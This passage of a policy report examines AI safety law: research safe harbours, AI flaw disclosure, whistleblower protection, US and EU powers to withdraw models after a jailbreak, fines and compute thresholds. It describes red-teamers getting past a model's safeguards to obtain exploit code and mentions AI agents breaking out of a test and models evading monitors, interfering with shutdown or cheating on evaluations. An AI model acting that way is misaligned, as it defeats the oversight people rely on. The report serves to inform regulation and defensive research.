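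Two American statutes add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and a developer could argue that a jailbreak exceeds the access its terms allow. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and a company might claim that its filters are such a lock. Either argument might fail in court, but few graduate students could afford to defend the lawsuit. OpenAI made a similar accusation when the New York Times sued it over copyright, arguing that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

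Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they chose milder attacks, delayed publication or shared results only with close contacts. Many preferred models such as Meta's Llama because they could download a copy and test it without risking their accounts. Legislators may therefore hear more about the models that are easiest to test than about those with the most users. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway, so it leaves out those who were too worried to start.

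### Two promises from developers

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy. It also agrees to treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under the copyright statute and waive any terms of service that would forbid the work. Under the technical safe harbour, it promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and to restore any that it suspends by mistake. Researchers need both because a company can end a project by closing an account, even if it never sues.

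In return, researchers would test only systems the policy covers and avoid harming users. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

The hardest question is who decides whether someone acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic made that decision themselves under their safe harbours for security research, so a company embarrassed by a finding could judge the person who found it. Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities, non-profits or a government research programme approve researchers instead. Each organisation would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. A company unwilling to share this power could at least publish its criteria and offer an appeal, ideally with independent review.

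OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, although the limits of that protection remained unclear. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined researchers' petition for a copyright exemption to study bias in generative AI. The US Copyright Office had advised that the main obstacle was companies' control over access to their platforms, which an exemption would not remove.

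The EU's Code of Practice goes further by having companies that sign it agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their released models. The evaluators must respect users' data, avoid endangering public safety and follow the company's disclosure policy, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. This comes close to both promises Longpre and colleagues wanted. But companies choose the evaluators from among those who apply for access, so the clause may offer little protection to a critic whose application they reject.

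### Disclosure in software security

The 90-day wait before publication in software security is part of a routine called coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports a flaw privately to the software's maker and keeps the details confidential while the maker reproduces the flaw, identifies the affected versions and writes a patch. The flaw also gets an identification number in a public database, so anyone running the software can check whether they need the patch.

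If a flaw affects several companies' products, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all and agree on a date to make it public. AI researchers need that service more often, because a jailbreak developed on one company's model often works on others. Telling only one developer leaves the rest exposed, but each additional developer told makes a leak more likely. In 2024 researchers didn't agree on whether to notify companies before publishing, and some companies were much more likely than others to reply.

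Many AI flaws also have no complete fix. Programmers can often correct the faulty lines in ordinary software, but a model trained to refuse one version of a harmful request may still answer another. Publishing after 90 days could then reveal a method that still works, while waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing. Redaction would help, as it does with incident reports, because researchers could publish on schedule and leave out only the method.

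The developer may also be unable to reproduce the flaw. Suppose a researcher's attack works in 3 of 20 attempts. If the true success rate is 15%, a developer that tries it ten times has about a 20% chance of seeing no successes, and might wrongly dismiss the report. The developer may have changed the model since the test. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it, so they may describe the weakness inaccurately. A researcher's report therefore needs the same details as a developer's test report, and the date of the test.

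### The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act

Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a bill on June 18, 2026, that would deal with some of these problems. According to her office's *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, the bill is modeled on the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs for ordinary software.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) is the version of the bill that the committee approved without opposition. NIST would work with the federal cybersecurity agency, companies, academics and civil society groups to agree on definitions, ways to rank flaws by severity, and norms for when to publish them. NIST would also create a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one, and a university or research institution could run it for NIST. All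 reporting would be voluntary.

The bill defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on an AI system's safety or security, whether or not anyone intends or suffers harm. This is far broader than the state laws' definition of an incident, which mostly requires an injury. A jailbreak found by a student would count as a flaw even if it harmed no one. A shared database could show whether several developers had the same flaw, which no single company's reports would reveal.

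However, the bill contains no safe harbour. A researcher who filed a report could be giving the developer evidence that they had breached its terms. Congress could fix this by barring civil claims and account bans against people who report in good faith and follow NIST's disclosure norms. That would make the bill more controversial. Nobody on the committee opposed it, probably in part because it imposes no obligations.

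Even so, Congress has been slow to act on the idea. CyberScoop's *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024) reports that the same committee approved an earlier version in September 2024. According to Saxena, Obernolte said in September 2026 that the committee's AI bills might be combined for a floor vote in December. If the bill passed that month, NIST's report to Congress would be due by December 2029, and the bill sets no earlier deadline for the database.

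### When the test itself is a crime

A company's promise not to sue cannot protect a researcher from prosecution. This matters most when researchers test whether an image model will produce child sexual abuse material, because a successful test creates an illegal image.

Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that Parliament extended British law on indecent photographs of children to "pseudo-photographs" in 1994. The definition covers any image that looks like a photograph, however it was made. That wording has lasted more than 30 years because it does not depend on a particular technology. But it made no exception for someone who creates an image to test a safeguard, which legislators in 1994 had little reason to foresee.

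As a result, developers could not properly test whether their safeguards worked, according to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025). Meanwhile, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

On November 12, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) announced clauses to permit testing for child abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government added them to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before the House of Lords, and the bill became law less than six months later, on April 29, 2026. The Act also makes it an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, to possess or supply an AI model adapted to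 produce child abuse images. Without an exemption, that offence would have applied to anyone examining such a model to see what it could do.

The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes the fix, a Technology Testing Defence that lets a minister permit particular organisations to do this testing for an appropriate purpose. Technology companies and child protection charities are the likely candidates. The Act leaves the details to regulations, which can impose safety conditions. The UK Government wanted to be able to fine authorised testers who broke those conditions.

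A tester therefore cannot rely on the Act alone. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only some of the Act's provisions came into force on June 29. The testing defence will have little practical effect until ministers make regulations for it, and it is unclear whether they have since done so.

American testers face a similar risk, because federal law prohibits computer-generated abuse images that are indistinguishable from real ones. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but the policy concerns computer misuse and does not legalise such images. The department can also withdraw it without a vote in Congress. Longpre and colleagues suggested that governments publish clear guidance on testing for illegal content and, where appropriate, create safe harbours, by statute if necessary. Congress could use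 the British defence as a model, although it would do better to set a deadline for the regulations.

### Keeping out bad actors

Developers worry that someone trying to build a weapon could claim to be a researcher. They often need to suspend suspicious accounts quickly, and a broad safe harbour might make them hesitate.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection should depend on what people do, which a court could check afterwards. Someone who extracted dangerous instructions and never reported the flaw would break the disclosure policy and lose protection. Criminal law would still apply and companies would still have to prevent misuse, so on this view a safe harbour gives malicious users nothing new.

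This answer is good for lawsuits but weaker for account bans. A civil claim is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack, so a developer loses little by promising not to sue honest researchers. But a ban can stop a malicious user halfway through, whereas a review months later cannot take back what that person has learned.

The amount of checking should therefore depend on the danger. A researcher studying bias or ordinary jailbreaks could start without prior approval and appeal if the company suspended the account. Someone testing whether a model helps with pathogens would need approval first, preferably from a university or public body, and would work through a traceable account. Britain has chosen prior approval for tests involving abuse images, where the result of a successful test does harm if it leaks. Requiring prior approval for all testing would shut out many of the people who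 find flaws, because companies could easily exclude their critics.

### Employees who report dangers

Employees can see unpublished tests and arguments about whether to launch, which outsiders cannot. For example, a biologist at the developer with the pathogen finding might learn that the published summary leaves out the tester who got past the safeguards.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

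But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The biologist qualifies, while a software engineer who read the same results in a shared document may not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. California's general labour law also protects employees who report suspected violations to the government, so "illusion" is too strong. The engineer could therefore report the misleading summary, but would have a weaker case if the model was dangerous and the company had broken no rule.

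CSIS compared nine frameworks and found whistleblower protections in all but two, New York's RAISE Act and the voluntary commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The gap in the RAISE Act matters less because New York's general labour law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They usually have to try to raise the matter with their employer before going to a public body, which includes Congress, a state legislature and any member of either. SB 53's own list of who can receive reports does not mention state legislators.

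In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former staff, and allows them to go public in some cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger. The directive covers reports of breaches, not of danger as such, but the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is broad enough that a serious danger will often involve a possible breach.

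Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has proposed federal protection for AI whistleblowers, according to Crowell & Moring. New York's general whistleblower law would be a better starting point than SB 53 because it protects engineers and contractors as well as biologists, and lets them all speak directly to a legislator.

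## Powers to stop a model and penalties for breaking the rules

Employees and outside researchers can report a dangerous model, but only its developer or a government can take it off the market. The US government did this once, in June 2026, after red-teamers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on a new Anthropic model. Congress had passed no law for withdrawing models, so officials used export controls.

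### The directive of June 12

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

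On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not give specific details of the security concern.

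The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no extra capability. But Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a commercial interest in the result.

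On June 26 Commerce let a group of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access on July 1, nearly three weeks after the letter. It had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments.

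### What the government gained and what it cost

The directive took a model off the market three days after launch, and the government had a fix and a set of promises within another 18 days, which is faster than any legislature could have acted.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company, without a draft rule or public comments. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers, one to put interim controls on emerging technologies and one to stop goods from reaching foreign military intelligence services. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under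 export law, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce has withdrawn the controls, so a court may now consider the case moot, and the same dispute could arise again with the next directive.

The directive's main drawback was that other developers could not tell from it which findings would put their own models at risk, because Commerce did not say how serious a jailbreak must be before it will act. Anthropic argued, probably correctly, that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness, so treating any jailbreak as grounds for a recall would halt all new releases.

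Outsiders also had no good way to check whether the decision was fair, because officials had published no standard to judge it against. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had already banned Anthropic, publicly celebrated the directive. Officials may still have acted purely on the technical evidence.

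Customers had no warning either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to find every internal tool that might call the two models and reroute it. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI.

The directive may also have made informal pressure more effective, because a company that has just seen a rival lose its best product will probably find informal requests hard to refuse. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

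Commerce could make its existing power more predictable by publishing a control with technical thresholds, as Mayer Brown suggests, so that developers know what would concern the government. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort those attacks need and how easily others could find the technique. The first score would have addressed the main dispute in June. Officials should be wary of adopting a scale that the companies wrote for themselves, but it would be a better starting point than nothing.

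### The European power and three American proposals

The European Commission has had a power designed for this purpose since August 2, 2026. Three proposals in the United States would create one.

| Power | Who decides | What they must establish | How long an order lasts | How the company can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | No fixed limit | EU courts |
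| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days | Hearing at the department; no court review before a final order, except of constitutional claims |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Secretary of Commerce | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | 90 days, renewable | Federal district court in Washington, then the appeals court |
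| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | That a "covered incident" has occurred | No fixed limit | Petition to the department within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Not reported | Not reported |

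Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission "request" that a company reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model, and a company that ignores the request can be fined. The Commission can demand documents and test the model first, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a suspected danger. The Commission may also negotiate with the company and make its promises binding. This procedure suits a developer that is willing to talk, but the Act sets no deadline for a decision, and the Commission would probably struggle to act within three days.

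The FRONTIER Act would allow a faster order with more safeguards than the June letter had. Under the U.S. House's July text, the order must identify the model, describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the restrictions. The secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide.

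However, the department that issued the order would also hear the challenge, and for up to 45 days a court could consider only constitutional claims. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have begun and ended without a judge examining the evidence. Congress could fix this by letting the district court review a provisional order within a week or so while the order stays in force.

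The bill's testing requirement also gives a secretary who wants more discretion a reason not to publish methods for assessing risks. The secretary must apply any published methods for assessing a risk before making a final finding, but no technical assessment is required if the department has published none. Congress should require the department to publish its methods.

The FRONTIER Act would be the only law under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might not prevent a repeat of June. The Commerce letter cited the danger of foreign military intelligence services obtaining the models, and an official who gave that reason again could argue that the limit did not apply. A court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the real reason.

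The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a kill switch and let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown or a milder measure after a covered incident, in proportion to the danger. Covered incidents include loss of control, interference with a shutdown, a model hiding its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage.

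But each must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so a test result alone could never trigger an order, and Amazon's finding would not have qualified. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the sponsors introduced the bill days after news of the Hugging Face break-in, though its text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It is unclear whether the bill would cover that attack, because the agents were taking part in an OpenAI test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so the government could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out, but OpenAI could reply that it was still a structured test.

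The company could petition the department to reconsider an order. The department would have five days to respond, and failure to do so would count as a refusal. Unlike a FRONTIER Act order, a shutdown order would have no expiry date, which is a serious omission in a bill that lets officials act before any hearing.

Anthropic's draft sets the highest bar for stopping a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Excluding every other agency would protect all developers, including Anthropic, from some of the arbitrary treatment the company complained of in June.

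In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within a day or so, but would have to weigh disputed technical claims in that time, probably without any training in AI. The judge might reasonably defer to the government, which would remove much of the protection that court review offers, or wait for better evidence while the model stayed on the market.

### Would a red-team result be enough?

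Suppose the developer with the pathogen finding releases its model even though one tester got past the safeguards. The test shows that the danger exists, but nobody knows of anyone planning an attack.

The Commission could probably act, because it would not have to show that an attack was close. The AI Kill Switch Act would give American officials no power until an incident had occurred, which could be far too late with a biological weapon. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the power to act would depend on whether the threat counted as "imminent".

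The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now even if no attack is close, so the secretary could act on the day the developer released the model. A judge used to the ordinary meaning of "imminent" might ask for evidence of an actual plot, which a red team can't supply. Legislators who want officials to be able to act on test results should settle this in the text, for example by stating that officials need not identify an attacker.

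An order would also do little about a model whose weights are already public. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions of a model, but the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Anyone else who had downloaded a copy could keep using it, so an order would have to come before release to be useful.

### Fines for a developer with $20 billion in revenue

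Most breaches will be less dramatic, such as a late report or a misleading summary. California's attorney general can go to court to seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. New York will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have allowed ten times as much. Illinois also relies on civil penalties sought by its attorney general. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

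A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. The table compares the largest fines with that revenue, assuming a 30-day breach for fines that accumulate daily.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Amount for this developer | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $3 million | 79 minutes |
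| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue | $600 million | 11 days |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary breach | $1 million per violation per day | $30 million | 13 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | $300 million | 5½ days |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an order | $20 million per day | $600 million | 11 days |

California would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach the European maximum penalty. Its courts have not yet decided how to count violations, for example whether one misleading sentence repeated in ten documents is one violation or ten.

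California's low maximum fine is easier to defend than it looks, because a much larger one would give companies a stronger reason to make weaker promises in their safety frameworks. The EU can impose heavier fines with less of this problem because its law sets the basic duties. If California wanted to raise its fines, it should first set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, as the FRONTIER Act would have federal officials do.

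Even the fines for defying an order are smaller than they seem. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer taking in $55 million a day would pay $10 million a day for a single violation of an emergency order. It would worry more about the bill's other penalties, which include a court injunction and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations.

The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general enforce its ordinary duties if they opt in, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. This would help if a federal administration lost interest in enforcement, but a state's lawsuit would have to pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. Crowell & Moring list two other bills meant to make it easier to sue over hacking by AI agents, Senators Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act. Damages could exceed any of the state fines, but they would be available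 only after someone had been harmed.

### The enforcement record so far

SB 53 has applied for 11 months, apparently with no publicly known fines or lawsuits. The Commission also appears to have announced no fines or formal information requests under its new powers over general-purpose models, though it has had those powers for only four months and could send a first request privately. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until January 2027.

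In a November report for the Carnegie Endowment on the year since SB 53 passed, Singer and colleagues treat the law as still taking shape. They list basic questions California has yet to settle, including which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort information about incidents. An attorney general would struggle to bring a strong case while the state was still working out how much detail it expects from a framework.

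*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. The attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. ARI was arguing for a stronger federal law, but its description is accurate, since SB 53 requires no audit. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that developers are complying.

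The lack of cases therefore has several possible explanations. Developers may be following their frameworks carefully, or the frameworks may be so vague that they are hard to break. The attorney general may be investigating in private, or may have received no tips. The law also defines an incident so narrowly that a company can have a serious failure, like the one involving Medicare's files, without having to report it.

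Legislators will learn only a little from California's anonymized annual summaries of incidents. They could learn much more by requiring the attorney general to publish how many complaints he receives under SB 53, how many investigations he opens and how many he closes without action. None of those figures would identify a company under investigation. If he had received 40 complaints and opened no investigations, legislators would have reason to ask about his staff and budget. If he had received no complaints, it would be more useful to examine whether employees and researchers can safely come forward.

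## Deciding which models are covered and keeping the rules current

Fines and emergency orders apply only to developers that the law covers. Legislators usually define coverage with numerical thresholds, which tend to go out of date before the rest of the statute. For example, a computing-power threshold chosen in 2023 may not suit the models of 2030.

### Compute thresholds and the revenue test

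Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, it is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion fragments, would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the Biden order. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25, a tenth as much, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. According to CSIS, lighter European duties on documentation and copyright start at 10^23.

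Most of the American duties also depend on revenue. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised that figure from $100 million while considering SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions a worry that companies will stay just below one limit or the other. Splitting a company in two would not avoid the revenue limit, because affiliates' revenue counts. But a start-up that has raised billions from investors and sold very little would not be "large".

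Bommasani and colleagues explain that legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate its compute before training begins, so it knows early which rules apply. Data-centre operators might also be able to confirm the figure. Test scores are available only after training, and user numbers only after release. But compute is a poor measure of danger. It does not reflect how many people use a model, and it is unclear how to count a model trained on another model's output. The statutory count also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions, even though many models can do more when they reason for longer. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should be at most an easy first filter.

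Outsiders also struggle to tell which models exceed the threshold. CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked only three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Claude Mythos Preview, which had completed AISI's simulated network attack the month before, was not among the three. It may still exceed the threshold, because developers rarely publish their training compute and Epoch has to estimate it. A legislator checking which companies SB 53 covers would have to rely largely on what the companies report.

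The threshold will also become outdated as algorithms improve. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* reports that algorithmic efficiency has historically doubled about every 16 months, with each doubling halving the compute developers need for the same result. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25 after about four and a half years. If efficiency doubled every eight months, this would take a little over two years.

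### What counts as a catastrophe

A large developer has to assess its models for "catastrophic risk", which the American laws define narrowly. Under the California Legislature's text, which New York copied, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

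- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude a model that helps a thousand criminals steal $5 million each, because no single theft comes near the threshold. The condition about human oversight probably excludes more cases. If a hacker used a model to attack a power grid and approved every step, the damage could exceed $1 billion without meeting the definition, because a person was supervising the model. Studies of uplift in hacking measure how much a model helps a human attacker, so a developer could find a large uplift and still reasonably conclude that the statute does not count it as a catastrophic risk.

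The EU's definition includes large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. CSIS finds that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current state law. The definition's broad wording should stay relevant longer than a list drawn up in 2025, but it also makes it harder for developers to know when they have looked hard enough for risks.

### Three hypothetical models

Suppose three developers release models that give equally good help with making a pathogen. A rich company trains a very large one. Another company trains a much more efficient one for about $10 million. A start-up with little revenue trains a large model and publishes its weights.

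| | Large model | Efficient model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Developer's annual revenue | $20 billion | $2 billion | $40 million |
| Duties in California and New York | All | None | Short transparency report and incident reports |
| Fines under those laws | Yes | No | No |
| Duties under the EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Documentation and copyright, unless the Commission designates the model | Systemic-risk duties |

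The American laws do not cover the efficient model at all, even though its developer could easily afford to comply. In a real example from Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below California's threshold, although US government tests indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar American models.

The start-up also has few duties. It does not have to write a safety framework, and its transparency report need not mention pathogens. The penalty clauses in both laws apply only to large frontier developers, so the start-up could ignore the duties it does have without risking a fine, unless prosecutors could rely on some other law. Illinois uses the same revenue limit. If the third developer were a New York university doing academic research, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* would exempt it altogether.

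Anyone who downloads the open-weight model and removes its safeguards is probably not covered either. California counts the original training run towards the compute of a modified model, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power themselves.

California's legislators knew about this gap. They wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

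A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would partly close the gap by using training cost. According to CSIS, it would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on models over the previous 12 months. The efficient model would qualify if its developer spent enough on other models. But $5 million will buy a much more capable model in a few years, so this threshold would also become outdated and might eventually cover models that nobody worries about.

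### Testing for capability instead

A law based on what a model can do would cover all three models, and it would not need a new threshold each time training became cheaper. Outsiders with access to a model could also repeat the capability test, whereas they cannot easily check how much compute a developer used.

But legislators would have to choose a test and a cutoff score, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how it counted cheating. Developers also wouldn't learn that the law covered a model until they had trained it, too late to comply with any rules about how to train it. And if a high score brought new obligations, companies would have a reason to test half-heartedly.

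A combination would probably work better. Every developer above a low compute threshold, say 10^24, could give a government institute brief access to its model for a standard set of tests. Only developers whose models scored above a certain level would take on the full duties. The start-up would lose a few days if its model proved harmless, and the institute could replace a test that had become too easy. Legislators would still have to let someone else change the tests, which some of them dislike.

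### Designation and delegated acts

The EU can already apply its systemic-risk rules to an efficient model trained with less compute than the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. A panel of independent scientists can alert the European Commission to a risky model below the threshold, or the Commission can act without an alert. The Commission then considers criteria listed in the Act, which Bommasani and colleagues summarise. These include the model's size, training cost and test results, and whether at least 10,000 registered businesses use it. If the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk, its developer takes on the same duties as the developer of a model above the threshold. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

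Designating a model below the threshold should be fairly quick because the Commission only has to decide about one model. However, it does not appear to have designated any such model so far, so nobody knows how long a contested case would take.

The Commission can change the threshold for everyone through a delegated act, a rule that updates details of a law with the legislators' advance permission. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts a text. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law. This power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal.

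This is a sensible arrangement for a technical number, because elected politicians can block a bad change without having to vote for every update. But the Commission does not seem to have used it to change the compute threshold, which was still 10^25 when CSIS finished its comparison in June 2026.

### The Code of Practice and the late standards

The Commission's AI Office began organising the Code of Practice in autumn 2024. Independent experts chaired four working groups, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on successive drafts. The final version came out on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the date set in the AI Act but three weeks before the duties began. The AI Office can arrange a revision of the code without amending the Act.

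The Code's unelected drafters settled some politically contested questions. CSIS reports that companies thought the Code's requirement for outside evaluators went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The requirement survived, with exceptions. Developers had extra bargaining power because the Code is voluntary and would have been of little use if no major company had signed it. Meta refused to sign anyway, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

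The EU had more trouble with technical standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The AI Act sets broad duties for these systems, including on accuracy and human oversight, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their committees work slowly because they seek consensus among experts from many countries. Many of these experts work for companies that can spare them, so industry strongly influences the result.

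By late 2025, companies still had no finished standards for meeting duties that would start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed those duties six days before they were due to start. Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, now have until December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months, and AI built into regulated products has until August 2, 2028, a delay of two years.

A flexible law can therefore fall as far behind as a rigid one. Legislators kept technical detail out of the AI Act partly so that it would not go out of date, but then needed another statute because the detail was late. The Act allowed the Commission to write its own specifications if the standards were not ready, but the Commission asked for more time instead. In July 2025, dozens of European companies had publicly requested a two-year pause, so the delay suited some of the businesses the rules would bind. A firmer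 law would require the regulator to issue temporary rules by a fixed date if the standards were late.

The Code was delayed much less than the standards, probably because its chairs could settle disputes. It also covered only a handful of developers, while the standards had to suit thousands of products.

### California's advice and New York's rules

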